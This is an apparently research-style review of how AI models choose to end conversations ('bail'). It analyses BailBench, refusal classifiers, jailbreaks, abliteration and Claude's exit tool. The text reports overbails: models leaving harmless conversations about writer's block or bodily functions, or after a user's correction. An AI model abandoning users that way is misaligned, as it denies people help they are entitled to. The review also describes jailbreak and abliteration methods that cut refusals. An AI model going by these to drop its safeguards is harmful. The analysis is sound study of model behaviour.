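When a user accurately corrected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it sometimes recognised its mistake and left. It once explained that ending the conversation "prevents the user from relying on potentially inaccurate information." This is a relevant reason for leaving, so the bail is not a scoring error. But the user loses the chance to get a corrected answer, and a difficult technical problem may take several corrections to solve.

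Writer's block is harder to classify. Some models left at high rates when a user mentioned struggling with it. Qwen sometimes seemed to confuse itself with the user, and gave as its reason for leaving that discussing its own struggles was too emotionally intense. This counts as an overbail because Qwen was answering the question about leaving, even though it had misunderstood the conversation. Ensign also saw larger models leave emotionally intense conversations, so confusion in small models can't be the whole explanation.

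Messages in capital letters, mentions of mental health, and subjects the model treated as disgusting could also make it leave the conversation. Ensign and colleagues worry that leaving when someone asks about a normal bodily function could make that person feel needlessly ashamed.

Overbails should not be treated as false bails when correcting a bail rate. If a model really chooses to leave a harmless conversation, such as one about writer's block, counting that choice as a false positive would lower the estimate of how often the model leaves. Researchers who want to describe the model's behaviour should keep overbails in the rate. Those who want to know how often an exit would harm users need to count overbails separately and have people judge whether leaving was justified. Ensign and colleagues give examples of overbails but no overall rate.

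Better scoring can remove false bails from the results, but reducing overbails requires changing when the model leaves or what happens when it does. Developers can tell a model to leave only as a last resort, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, though Ensign and colleagues caution that this may also prevent some bails that matter.

They suggest making exits less final as an alternative. Auren, an app built on Claude, lets the model block a user for a limited time, and the blocks can grow longer or become permanent after repeated or very serious abuse. Another option is to let the model choose not to reply without closing the conversation, so that it could respond again if the user changed the subject or calmed down. A user who had only mentioned writer's block would lose much less this way than if the conversation had ended for good.

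## Leaving without refusing

Ensign and colleagues estimated how often models leave conversations without refusing, because if models left only when they also refused, a bail would be little more than an emphatic refusal. The estimates range from 0 to about 35%, depending on the model and the set-up. The highest are hard to dismiss, but the lower ones depend on an approximation that can be badly wrong.

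### Multiplying two rates

A model that calls the bail tool or writes the bail string may output nothing else, which leaves no reply to label as a refusal or an answer. Ensign and colleagues therefore also sampled replies to the same prompts with no exit on offer, and had a classifier label the refusals. For each prompt, they multiplied the share of replies that weren't refusals by the bail rate with the exit, then averaged over all $N$ prompts:

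$$\hat q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-r_i)\,b_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the refusal rate on prompt $i$ without an exit, and $b_i$ is the bail rate on the same prompt with one.

Multiplying the rate of leaving by the rate of not refusing gives the correct rate of leaving without refusing if refusing and leaving are independent on each prompt. Suppose instead that a model refuses a prompt half the time and leaves exactly when it refuses. Both rates are 50%, so the product is 25%, although the model never leaves without refusing. If it left exactly when it complied, the product would still be 25%, but the true rate would be 50%.

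Multiplying the rates prompt by prompt avoids one serious error. Suppose a model always refuses and always leaves on half of the prompts, and does neither on the others. Multiplying its overall rates of leaving and of not refusing would give 25%, but the product for each prompt is zero, which is correct. The approximation can be wrong only on prompts where the model's behaviour varies between attempts.

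Even without independence, the two rates limit what the true figure $q$ for a prompt can be:

$$\max(0,\,b-r)\le q\le\min(b,\,1-r)$$

The rate at which a model leaves without refusing can't be higher than the rate at which it leaves or the rate at which it complies. If a model leaves more often than it refuses, it must sometimes leave without refusing.

| Refusal rate | Bail rate | Product | Possible true figure |
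|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0–50% |
| 10% | 40% | 36% | 30–40% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.5% | 0–5% |
| 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The product is a good estimate when refusals are rare. When a model usually, but not always, refuses, as in the third row, the true figure could be zero or ten times the estimate.

The method also assumes that offering an exit doesn't change how often the model would refuse. A model that can leave might refuse less, because leaving also avoids the request. If its whole output is a tool call, the user gets no help either way, and asking whether the model refused amounts to asking whether it would have complied without the exit.

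The bail prompt allows a direct measurement because the model has already answered the user when it receives the prompt. Researchers can label the reply and the choice from the same run, then count how often each combination occurs. *What drives LLM bail* sorted its runs on Gemma-3-12B this way. Ensign and colleagues describe only the product, but Ensign has published the raw outputs, so others should be able to compare the product with a direct count for the bail prompt. Close agreement would make the product more credible for the tool and the string too, but it wouldn't be conclusive because models respond to those exits so differently.

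Researchers could also get a reply after a tool call by returning an empty result and letting the model continue. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did something similar unprompted when it agreed to write a story after 13 tool calls. This looks like a bail without a refusal, although the model agreed only after its attempts to leave had failed.

### Labelling the refusals

The estimate also depends on the classifier. Ensign and colleagues used Nous Research's *Minos Refusal Classifier*, a small language model that sorts replies into refusals and non-refusals. It counts a reply as a refusal even when the model declines because it lacks an ability, such as when a text-only model says it can't draw a bee. Nous Research's example refusals are all explicit, with phrases such as "I cannot", so Minos may be worse at detecting indirect refusals.

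Nous Research gives no error rate for Minos, but a rival developer, natong19, has tested it. *Refusal Classifier* reports that Minos missed 118 of 2,900 refusals (4.1%) and wrongly flagged 103 of 2,900 other replies as refusals (3.6%). The labels came from a vote among several classifiers and a language model, so the test could overlook mistakes that Minos shares with them.

Missing 4.1% of refusals can inflate the estimated rate of no-refusal bails when a model refuses nearly everything. If a model refused every request and bailed 40% of the time, its true rate of no-refusal bails would be zero, but the estimate would be 4.1% × 40%, or about 1.6%. Most models' estimates on BailBench are at most slightly higher than that.

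Other methods for detecting refusals make larger errors, and not always in the same direction. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a list of typical refusal phrases missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. *What drives LLM bail* also labelled refusals by matching phrases, so some cases where Gemma seemed to comply and then leave may have been indirect refusals.

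By contrast, human annotators in *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found a substantive answer in 136 of 500 replies (27%) that an automated judge had labelled refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that automated judges tended to over-report refusals. In seven of the eight cases where they disagreed with a human reader about whether a model had declined, the judges had labelled the reply a refusal. Such false refusal labels make no-refusal bails look rarer than they are, while missed refusals make them look more common.

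Partial refusals are hard to classify, even for people. A model might, for example, explain how balloon payments work but decline to hide them in a contract. The two annotators in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. Minos has only two labels, so a bail after a partial refusal counts as a no-refusal bail only if Minos labels the reply a non-refusal.

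### Real conversations and BailBench

Ensign and colleagues report no-refusal bails in 0 to 13% of WildChat and ShareGPT conversations, depending on the model, the exit method and the dataset. They count a conversation only if it contains a bail and no refusal at any point. If a model refuses the second request, complies with the next eight and then leaves, the conversation doesn't count. This rule makes no-refusal bails look rarer in long conversations.

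The 13% is also uncorrected. Other models' replies in the logs may have raised it, and false bails affect it more than they affect the overall bail rate. A model that translates the bail prompt has usually just complied with a request for a translation, so the false bail looks like a bail without a refusal. If, for example, 220 of 1,000 scored bails are false and all follow compliance, while half of the 780 real ones follow a refusal, then 610 bails appear to involve no refusal. Of these, 36% are false, compared with 22% of all bails.

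An earlier refusal by ChatGPT could also inflate the count of no-refusal bails. If that refusal makes the tested model more likely to leave, but the tested model never refuses, the bail can be counted as no-refusal even though a refusal helped cause it.

On BailBench, the estimated rate of leaving without refusing is below 2% for most models and at most 10% for all but Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, which reaches 35%. Hermes left so many conversations, including harmless ones, that its figure is weak evidence about refusals.

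Even when the estimated no-refusal rate is low, a large share of bails can come without a refusal, because bails are rare on BailBench. A model that leaves 4% of the time and has a no-refusal rate of 2% would be complying in half of the cases where it leaves. Ensign and colleagues don't report the share of bails that come without a refusal, which would show how closely the two behaviours go together.

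BailBench is also poorly suited to measuring no-refusal bails, because a model that refuses most harmful requests has few opportunities to comply and then leave. Harmless requests from abusive users would provide more opportunities, but BailBench has none. The abuse experiment by Guey and colleagues suggests how such a test might work. After five increasingly abusive messages, xAI's Grok 4.5 did visible work on the task in 44 of 48 final replies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 38. Neither model ever declared an unconditional end to the conversation. The models had no way to leave, so we don't know whether they would have finished the work and then left.

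### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks produced much higher estimates. Ensign and colleagues tested several on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, choosing ones that appeared to work. They sent the jailbreak as the first message, got the model to agree to it, and then sent each BailBench prompt. When a model didn't agree at first, they sampled with more randomness or supplied the beginning of its reply.

Without a jailbreak, the two models had estimated no-refusal bail rates of 0 to 2%. With one, the rate was as high as 34%. Some of the jailbreaks reduced refusals, but many made no-refusal bails much more common.

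Part of such an increase can happen without any extra bails. If a model bails 10% of the time on every prompt, and a jailbreak cuts its refusal rate from 90% to 20%, the product of the bail rate and the non-refusal rate rises from 1% to 8%. But this can't fully explain a figure of 34% unless the model was already bailing at least that often, since the product is never higher than the bail rate. Ensign and colleagues also report that jailbreaks tended to raise the bail rate itself.

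The approximation can't account for all of the 34% either. For a single prompt, the product can be at most 25% when the true figure is zero. An average of 34% therefore requires some prompts on which the model really did leave without refusing. In the least favourable case, the model always complies and leaves on 12% of the prompts, and on the other 88% it refuses half the time and leaves exactly when it refuses:

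$$0.12\times100\%+0.88\times25\%=34\%$$

The true rate would then be 12%, which is the minimum if the measured refusal and bail rates are accurate, and is still far above the estimate without a jailbreak. An estimate of 13%, like the highest one for real conversations, could in principle come entirely from bails that accompany refusals.

Classifier errors are also unlikely to explain the highest result, 34%. Even if a model refused and left every time, Minos would have to miss about a third of its refusals to produce that figure. It missed about 4% in natong19's test, though it might miss more in jailbroken replies. A model that has agreed to play an unrestricted character may sound cooperative but provide nothing useful, and Minos could classify that reply as compliance.

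The cause of the extra bails is less clear. A jailbreak pressures a model not to refuse but usually doesn't discourage it from leaving, so leaving may be the easiest remaining way to avoid the request. The model may also be reacting to the jailbreak itself, which Ensign and colleagues list among the situations in which models leave. In that case, the harmful request might hardly matter. Researchers could test this by following the jailbreak with harmless requests. If the model left just as often, the jailbreak would be the likely cause.

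The experimenters would also need a control in which an ordinary exchange replaces the jailbreak, because the original BailBench prompts have no earlier messages. When they write the start of the model's agreement, the conversation also contains words the model didn't choose. Text by another model can change bail rates a great deal, and these words might have a similar effect.

### Models altered to refuse less

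A jailbreak adds text to the conversation, but developers can also reduce refusals by changing the model. In a method called abliteration, they look for a direction in the model's activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers, and remove that direction. Other developers had used this method to make the three altered versions of Qwen3-8B, and had also trained one of them further.

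All three altered versions refused less than the original. In principle, this alone could explain why the estimated rate of no-refusal bails rose from 3% to as much as 31% with some exits. The estimate multiplies the bail rate by the non-refusal rate. If the original bailed 31% of the time and refused 90% of the time, its estimate would be 3.1%, and removing all the refusals would raise it to 31% with no change in the bail rate. Their bail rates before multiplication would show whether the altered versions bailed more often.

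But fewer refusals can only raise the product, so they don't explain why two of the three versions left less often with the bail prompt. Ensign and colleagues suggest that the requests people use to find the refusal direction would often also make a model leave, so removing the direction might remove part of the tendency to leave. They add that the effect may be narrow enough to matter less for exits described in the system prompt.

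If that is right, refusing and leaving partly overlap inside the model. The steering results for Gemma-3-12B also suggest some overlap, because separating the two behaviours took some adjustment.

Ensign and colleagues also interviewed altered models about hypothetical scenarios. The models tended to describe themselves as tools for providing information and to trust the user's judgement. One wrote that "the responsibility for the act lies with you." A model with this attitude would presumably leave less often, which fits the results for the bail prompt but not the increases with other exits. However, a model's description of itself may not be a good guide to its behaviour.

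Abliteration could also have made the models worse at understanding the exits. Testing them on harmless prompts would help check this. All three versions come from the same small model, Qwen3-8B, so the pattern may not appear in other models.

### Comparing models

Ensign and colleagues also asked whether models that refuse more often on BailBench leave more often. They plotted each model's refusal rate against its bail rate with the bail prompt, averaged over both orders of the options, and saw no clear relationship.

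They then ran two statistical tests. Kendall's $\tau$ takes every pair of models and checks whether the one that refuses more also leaves more. If $C$ pairs agree in this way and $D$ pairs go the other way, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both rates, and −1 means the orders are opposite. Distance correlation can also detect less regular patterns, such as models with moderate refusal rates leaving most often. Neither test gave a statistically significant result.

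This doesn't establish that the two rates are independent, because a moderate relationship can easily go undetected in a small sample. With 20 models, for example, $\tau$ would have to be above about 0.32 to be significant at the 5% level. Even if the model that refuses more also leaves more in 65% of pairs, the result would probably not be significant. Position bias makes a relationship harder to detect because it can change a model's average bail rate for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

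Even convincing evidence that refusal and bail rates are uncorrelated across models wouldn't show that models leave without refusing. Suppose one model refuses 90% of prompts and leaves on 2%, while another refuses 60% and leaves on 20%. The second model refuses less and leaves more, but both could still leave only when they refuse. Comparing models can show whether refusal rates help predict bail rates, but not whether a model refuses and leaves in the same conversation.

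Developers shouldn't assume that a model that refuses more than another will also leave more. A weak relationship between refusal and bail rates would make sense if developers don't deliberately train most models on when to leave, since the bail rate could then vary with other parts of the training.

### Refusing and staying

Models also refuse without leaving, and this must be common on BailBench. If a model refuses 70% of the time and leaves 4% of the time, it refuses and stays at least 66% of the time. GPT-4, for example, refused most BailBench prompts but rarely left.

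When Ensign and colleagues looked for prompts that made a model refuse and stay, the most effective ones involved immediate danger to other people, as in the bomb case. They suggest that the model stays to talk the user out of causing harm. This is plausible, but the examples don't test it, because these requests differ from others in more than the danger. Researchers could compare the bomb case with one in which the police have already removed the bomb and the user still wants to hide the evidence. The request would still be criminal, but nobody would be in danger. If the model refused both times but left only in the second case, that would support the explanation. If it stayed both times, it might just be treating a refusal as enough.

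If models sometimes stay to protect someone, that would also explain why more harmful requests don't always produce more bails. A very harmful request gives a model a stronger reason to refuse, but it can also give the model a reason to keep talking, so a single measure of how strongly a model objects would not predict both refusing and bailing.

This makes it reasonable to treat refusing and leaving as distinct, but they may still share causes. A harmful request can lead to both, and a model might leave partly because it has just refused. The best evidence that models can leave without refusing comes from jailbreaks on two small Qwen models, where the estimates are too high for the approximation alone to explain. For most other models, the estimates are low enough that the approximation and missed refusals could explain much or all of them. Counting exits directly with the bail prompt on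 a wider range of models, and having people check the replies labelled as compliance, would show much more clearly how often models leave without refusing.

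## The exit tool in Claude

In most of the experiments described so far, using an exit had no effect on the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) announced an exit that does end the chat, available to these two models in the company's consumer chat products since August 2025. Claude is given rules about when to use it, so how often it leaves depends on those rules as well as on any preferences it might have.

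### The feature and its rules

Anthropic tells Claude to end a chat only when the user explicitly asks for it, or as a last resort when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope left of a productive conversation. Claude must not end the chat if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

Once Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it. Their other chats stay open, and they can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, so they don't have to lose a long conversation. In an example Anthropic published, a user asks for a demonstration of the exit, and Claude warns that it will close the chat permanently and asks for confirmation.

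Users of Microsoft's Bing Chat had complained that it ended conversations too often, but Anthropic expects that the vast majority of Claude users will never notice the exit tool, even when they discuss very controversial subjects. A reporter for The Decoder's article *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* tried to get Claude to end a chat, but it kept responding. One attempt can't show how often Claude ends conversations, and Anthropic's announcement gives no rate.

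The announcement also names only Opus 4 and 4.1. At least one major product, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, still had no exit in April 2026. When Anthropic interviewed a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, about its situation that month, the model repeatedly raised the concern that it could not end conversations there. A Claude model may therefore have an exit in one product but not in another.

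### What Anthropic tested first

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4's preferences before releasing it. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on safety tests, describes two experiments that are relevant to leaving conversations.

In the first, Opus 4 saw two tasks at a time and had to complete whichever it preferred. The tasks varied in difficulty, topic and likely effect on the world. Some were ways to opt out, such as "Do nothing" or "Discontinue this interaction". After 75 rounds, Anthropic gave every task an Elo rating and used the average rating of the opt-out tasks as a baseline. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% fell below this baseline, compared with 7.9% of those with a positive effect.

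These figures are shares of tasks, and they don't show how often Opus 4 would opt out of any particular one. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that the model picks task A over task B is

$$P(\text{A over B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. A task rated 20 points below the baseline would still win about 47% of its comparisons with an average opt-out task. If every harmful task were that close to the baseline, all of them would count as tasks that the model would rather avoid, yet it would choose them almost half the time.

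The second experiment measured exits directly. Anthropic created 850 simulated users in 18 categories, some typical of real use and others chosen for their worrying behaviour. A Claude-based agent played each user, and Opus 4 could end the conversation at any time. Opus 4 left most often when conversations involved harmful requests, privacy violations or sexual content. It left least often when the user wanted help with code, legal advice or an explanation of a concept. The rates for each category appear only in a chart.

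This design avoids some of the problems with replayed ChatGPT logs, because Opus 4 wrote all its own replies and the simulated user responded to them. Anthropic also reported the categories separately, which matters because it deliberately included more troublesome users than occur in practice. But the categories are small. If each user had one conversation, there were about 47 conversations per category on average, and a rate of 50% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

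The rates also depend on a cutoff, because Anthropic counted only the conversations that Opus 4 ended before turn 7. It chose turn 7 because when two copies of Opus 4 talked to each other and could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns on average. Those conversations usually ended naturally, after the copies had thanked each other profusely, so their length may have little to do with how long the model tolerates a harmful user. A model that ended 60% of its conversations with abusive users, all at turn 9, would score 0%, lower than a model that ended 30% of them at turn 4.

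Anthropic says that Opus 4 could end the conversation in this test, but mentions no rules for using this ability. In the published example, a user insults Opus 4 twice. It asks how it can help both times, then leaves at the end of its second reply. That might have been too early under the rules announced three months later. We therefore can't use the test to estimate how often Opus 4 leaves in the product, even with similar users.

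### How the measurements changed

Anthropic did not keep repeating the simulated conversations in its later welfare assessments. Several system cards report related results, but the measure changes from one to the next:

| Model | Date | What Anthropic examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Tasks compared with opting out | 87.2% of harmful tasks rated below opting out |
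| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Exits from simulated conversations | More exits with harmful or sexual requests |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Tasks compared with opting out | Preferred over 97% of non-harmful tasks to opting out |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Interviews | Asked to be able to refuse interactions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Interviews | Raised the lack of an exit in Claude Code |
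| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Trades between an exit and other benefits | Exit among the least preferred changes |

Only the task comparisons for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 come close to being a series. Opus 4 preferred about 90% of tasks with a positive or ambiguous effect to opting out. Anthropic followed the same procedure for Opus 4.5 and reported in its *System Card* (2025) that the model preferred over 97% of non-harmful tasks to opting out. The newer model therefore seems somewhat more willing to take on ordinary work, but these comparisons don't show whether it would leave a conversation that went badly.

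Interviews record a model's stated preferences rather than how often it leaves conversations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model's responses included requests for the ability to refuse interactions in its own interest, some form of memory and a say in decisions. Anthropic also ran about 50 automated interviews with Mythos Preview on each of 17 aspects of its situation, and the model's responses about dealing with abusive users were consistently negative.

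The task comparisons in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 resemble the earlier ones but have no opt-out baseline. Anthropic ranked 3,600 tasks against each other using Elo ratings. Only the differences between these ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every task would change nothing. Without opt-out tasks to mark the zero point, the ranking shows which tasks Opus 4.8 likes least, but not which ones it would skip if it could.

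Anthropic also asked Opus 4.8 to choose between a change to its own circumstances and becoming more helpful or harmless. When the alternative was more helpfulness, the ability to end conversations was among the changes it was least willing to choose. It was more willing to choose having Anthropic consider its views on training and tell it about its mistakes. The absolute rates depended on the framing, and models chose more changes for themselves when they read that the question came from Anthropic's welfare team. The ability to end conversations ranked near the bottom even without that statement.

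This doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 would seldom use an exit. A model might expect to need one rarely and so give up little for it, but still leave when a user becomes abusive. The ranking also depended on who would benefit. Opus 4.8 chose the ability to end the conversation 36 percentage points more often when the change applied to one other copy instead of the copy answering.

### An independent test of Claude Sonnet 4.6

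*AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse* (Mehta, 2026), a self-published study by independent researcher Kuber Mehta, examines whether having an exit tool changes how a model talks even when it stays in the conversation. Mehta ran 96 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a tool for ending the chat and 112 in which it did not.

He wrote 24 scripts for users in eight categories, each with five to eight messages. He sent the messages in order, whatever Claude replied, until the script ended or Claude left. With the exit available, he ran each script twice in each of two wordings. The instructions included a paragraph that closely followed Anthropic's rules, which tell Claude to leave only as a last resort or when the user asks, and never when the user may be at risk. Claude left 24 times. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, which treat every conversation as independent.

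| What the user does | Conversations | Exits | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks Claude to end the chat | 12 | 12 | 100% | 76–100% |
| Keeps making a harmful request | 16 | 8 | 50% | 28–72% |
| Sends "what" or "ping" endlessly | 8 | 2 | 25% | 7–59% |
| Is rude but wants help with a task | 12 | 2 | 17% | 5–45% |
| Insults Claude repeatedly | 16 | 0 | 0% | 0–19% |
| Insists that Claude exists to serve them | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0–24% |
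| Depends on Claude emotionally | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0–24% |
| Is in distress and asks Claude to stay | 8 | 0 | 0% | 0–32% |
| All conversations | 96 | 24 | 25% | |

The overall exit rate of 25% mostly reflects how many scripts Mehta wrote for each category. Half of the exits were in conversations where the user had asked for one. Without those conversations, Claude left 12 of 84, or 14%. Without the persistent harmful requests as well, it left 4 of 68, or 6%.

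Two of the exits look like overbails. The users were frustrated but still wanted help, nobody had asked Claude to leave, and the conversation could have been productive. With only 12 conversations, the true exit rate for such users could be about 5% or well over 40%.

#### Verbal abuse

Claude stayed in all 16 conversations with users who insulted it. Mehta had expected abuse to trigger the exit, partly because people online complain that Claude ends conversations with rude users too quickly. In one of the 16 conversations, a user called Claude a moron and asked for a haiku, then insulted each new attempt. Claude kept writing haikus, and by the end it was asking what the user needed.

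Claude did not exit any of the sixteen conversations, but its true exit rate could still be as high as about 19%. The conversations came from only four scripts, and if Claude always made the same decision on a given script, the upper limit would be 49%.

The difference between abuse and harmful requests is more convincing. If 8 exits were spread at random among those 32 conversations, all 8 would land in the half with harmful requests only about once in 800 times. The conversations share scripts, so this figure overstates the evidence, but Claude still seems more likely to leave over a harmful request than over insults.

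Mehta concludes that Claude doesn't class a stream of insults as the kind of abuse that justifies leaving. This is plausible, but Claude may instead recognise the abuse and conclude that it isn't yet allowed to leave. The rules allow an exit only when no hope remains of a productive conversation, and a user who still wants a haiku has left Claude something productive to do. Scripts in which the user insults Claude and requests nothing would help to separate these explanations.

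Claude may also prefer to stay. Mehta quotes a finding from the Mythos Preview card that the model, when asked directly, said it would in most cases rather try to help abusive users than leave. That was a different model answering an interview question, but its answer fits Sonnet 4.6's behaviour.

#### Users in distress

Claude stayed in all eight conversations with distressed users. Mehta calls this the cleanest positive finding in the experiment, but eight conversations are too few to show that the rule had any effect. If Claude had left these conversations at the same 14% rate as conversations without a request to leave, it would still have stayed in all eight about 29% of the time.

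Mehta also did not include a version without the rule. Claude stayed with all 12 emotionally dependent users too, though the rules mention only people who may be at risk. It might stay with someone in distress without being told to, just as the models Ensign and colleagues tested refused to help a bomber but kept talking.

#### Staying can mean giving in

Mehta writes that Claude kept refusing in the eight harmful conversations it didn't leave, but he later describes two in which it provided the information. In one, a user who claimed to be a medical student asked which doses of common painkillers are dangerous. Claude gave the full answer at once and repeated it several times when asked.

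Claude evidently didn't consider this request harmful, so it had no reason under the rules to leave. As Mehta points out, an exit can't protect against requests that a model doesn't recognise as harmful. Without the two cases, the exit rate rises from 50% to 57%, or 8 of the 14 conversations in which Claude presumably saw a problem.

#### Tone

To measure Claude's tone, Mehta had a second copy of Sonnet 4.6 score every conversation from 1 to 5 on nine traits, without being told whether an exit had been available. When Claude could leave, it scored about 0.47 points higher on appeasement with abusive users and 0.44 higher with persistent harmful requests, although Mehta had expected it to be firmer. The 95% intervals start just above zero, at 0.02 and 0.06. With eight categories and nine traits, chance alone would produce about three or four intervals that exclude zero, so neither result is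 strong evidence.

The overall figure for firmness also depends on how the categories are weighted. Mehta reports that scores for boundary strength, or how firmly Claude held its position, fell by 0.06 with the exit available, with an interval from −0.42 to −0.02. The interval's midpoint is −0.22, which is also the average of the eight category differences if each counts equally. The −0.06 is the difference between the averages over all conversations, so he seems to have weighted the estimate and its interval differently.

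Most of the −0.22 comes from users who asked Claude to end the chat. Claude scored 1.42 points lower with them because it said something like "Sure thing!" and left instead of explaining that it couldn't. The average change for the other seven categories is only −0.05. Being able to leave shortened Claude's goodbyes, but there is little sign that it made Claude less firm in general.

Claude received the tool and the paragraph of rules together, so either could have caused any difference between the two groups. Mehta suggests that the words "last resort" may have discouraged Claude from being the one to escalate. The group without an exit also included conversations from earlier pilot runs, so the two groups had slightly different mixes of scripts.

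### Following a rule and wanting to leave

The rules for ending a chat can cause exits that Claude didn't want and prevent others that it would have chosen. When a user asks Claude to end a chat and it does, the exit is evidence that Claude follows instructions. Claude would probably have left even if it had been enjoying the conversation, supposing it can enjoy one. When Claude stays with someone in distress, it may likewise be following a rule.

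In the following invented example, the same model has 1,000 conversations under each of two offers and follows both perfectly. The open offer is an instruction to leave whenever it would prefer to, and the restricted offer uses Anthropic's rules.

| Conversations | Number | Exits with the open offer | Exits with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to leave, but it would prefer to stay | 10 | 0 | 10 |
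| Model would prefer to leave, and the rules allow it | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model would prefer to leave, but the rules forbid it | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Model would prefer to stay, and nobody asks it to leave | 890 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 30 (3%) |

The model's preferences are the same in both columns, but it leaves more than three times as often with the open offer (10%) as under the rules (3%). In a third of its exits under the rules, it would have preferred to stay. Calculating the 10% rate from the 3% rate requires knowing how many times the rules stopped the model from leaving, which a log of exits doesn't record.

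The rules leave some room for preference, because they set out when Claude may leave a user who keeps making harmful requests but don't clearly require it to. Sonnet 4.6 left only half the time. Its choice could depend partly on whether it wanted to go. It could equally depend on whether it thought one more attempt might work, which is a judgement the rules call for.

One could fairly easily rerun Mehta's scripts with the same tool but replace the rules with an open offer to leave. If Claude then left abusive users, the rules had probably been stopping it from leaving. If it still stayed, the rules would be a less likely reason for the zero. Removing only the rule about users at risk would test whether Claude needs that rule.

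Sonnet 4.6's 25% exit rate is about eleven times the 2.2% median for Anthropic's models on BailBench, which let models leave if they would "prefer to switch". This ratio doesn't measure how much more willing Sonnet 4.6 is to leave, because Mehta's users, unlike those in BailBench, kept up the pressure for several messages, and half of Sonnet 4.6's exits were at the user's request.

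## How to compare bail rates measured in different ways

Few published bail rates are directly comparable, because the experiments behind them differ in many ways. The table compares the set-ups of the main experiments.

| Experiment | Exit | Wording | Order of options | Who wrote the earlier replies | Unit | Denominator | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensign and colleagues, BailBench | Tool, string, bail prompt | "Prefer to switch", plus 31 rewordings | Both | Tested model | Output | All outputs | 59 prompts |
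| Ensign and colleagues, real conversations | Tool, string, bail prompt | "Prefer to switch" | Both | ChatGPT | Conversation | All conversations | None |
| Dhoot and colleagues, BailBench | Bail prompt | "Prefer to switch" | Leave first | Tested model | Output | Clear outputs | Same 59 prompts |
| *What drives LLM bail*, main run | Bail prompt | "Prefer to switch" | Both | Tested model | Output | Clear cases where both orders agree | None |
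| Anthropic, simulated users | Working exit | No rules mentioned | Not applicable | Tested model | Conversation | All conversations in a category | Some ordinary users |
| Mehta, scripted users | Working tool | Last resort only | Not applicable | Tested model | Conversation | All conversations | None |

The safest comparisons are between rates in the same row, measured with the same exit. For example, when two models get the bail tool on BailBench, only the model differs. The same is true when Dhoot and colleagues test a model before and after training.

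Only one pair of rows comes close to matching. Dhoot and colleagues used the same messages and bail prompt as Ensign and colleagues, so readers can compare their rates with the older models' rates for the leave-first order. Dropping unclear answers can only raise a rate, so it doesn't explain why the newer models' rates are so low. The sampling settings might matter, since Dhoot and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 (a fairly high level of randomness) and switched off the models' reasoning. The 3.9% median for older open-weight models suits this comparison less well, because Ensign and colleagues don't attribute it to a single exit.

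The other rates have no close match. Claude left half of Mehta's conversations with persistent harmful requests, and one older model left 32% of real conversations, but the users, the instructions and the source of the earlier replies all differ. Correcting for false bails and for the use of another model's replies would not remove the other differences.

### A crossed design

A crossed design tests every model on every prompt with every exit. It uses several wordings of each exit and presents the bail prompt's options in both orders. The tested model writes all the earlier replies itself.

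If every model gets the same prompts, worse requests can't explain why one model left more often. Testing every model with every exit method separates the effect of the model from that of the method. If researchers tested one model only with the tool and another only with the bail prompt, the model or the method could explain a gap between their bail rates.

Testing several wordings shows whether a result depends on one particular phrase. The wordings should also match across exits. The standard bail prompt mentions feeling upset and the standard tool description doesn't, so a fair comparison would test each exit with and without that mention. Running both orders reveals position bias if researchers compare the orders prompt by prompt.

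Letting the model write its own replies rules out the effect of another model's text. This is easy on BailBench, where the only reply is the model's answer to a single message. In longer conversations, the user also has to respond to what the model wrote. Mehta's fixed scripts kept the user's messages identical, but the messages didn't always fit the model's replies. In one conversation, Claude had just supplied a table of drug doses when the scripted user asked why it was blocking the information. A simulated user would avoid this, but each model would then face a slightly different conversation.

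In one of its tests, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* gave an original model and its retrained versions identical conversations written by the original. This helps show how retraining changed the models' responses to the same text, but not how often each model would end up in that situation. A retrained model that makes fewer mistakes may rarely meet an angry user, however it would react to one. Where possible, researchers should therefore test models both on identical conversations and on conversations each model produces itself.

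Ensign and colleagues have already done much of this on BailBench, and their outputs are public. A full design takes a lot of computation, though. Three wordings each of the tool, the string and the bail prompt, with both orders for the bail prompt, make 12 conditions. At ten outputs for each of the 1,630 prompts, that is 195,600 outputs per model, not counting the extra reply for each bail prompt.

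The design also needs a comprehension check, in which the user tells the model to leave. A model that understands the exit and follows the instruction should use it. Mehta's scripts include this check, although he wrote them for another purpose. Claude left all 12 conversations where the user asked it to, so not knowing how to use the tool can't explain why it stayed in all 16 abusive ones.

Gemma-4-12B never left in Dhoot and colleagues' tests, so it would be a good candidate for the check. If it didn't give the leave symbol even when told to, its 0% bail rate would be very weak evidence about its preferences. Researchers should report such a result as a failed measurement rather than as a low bail rate.

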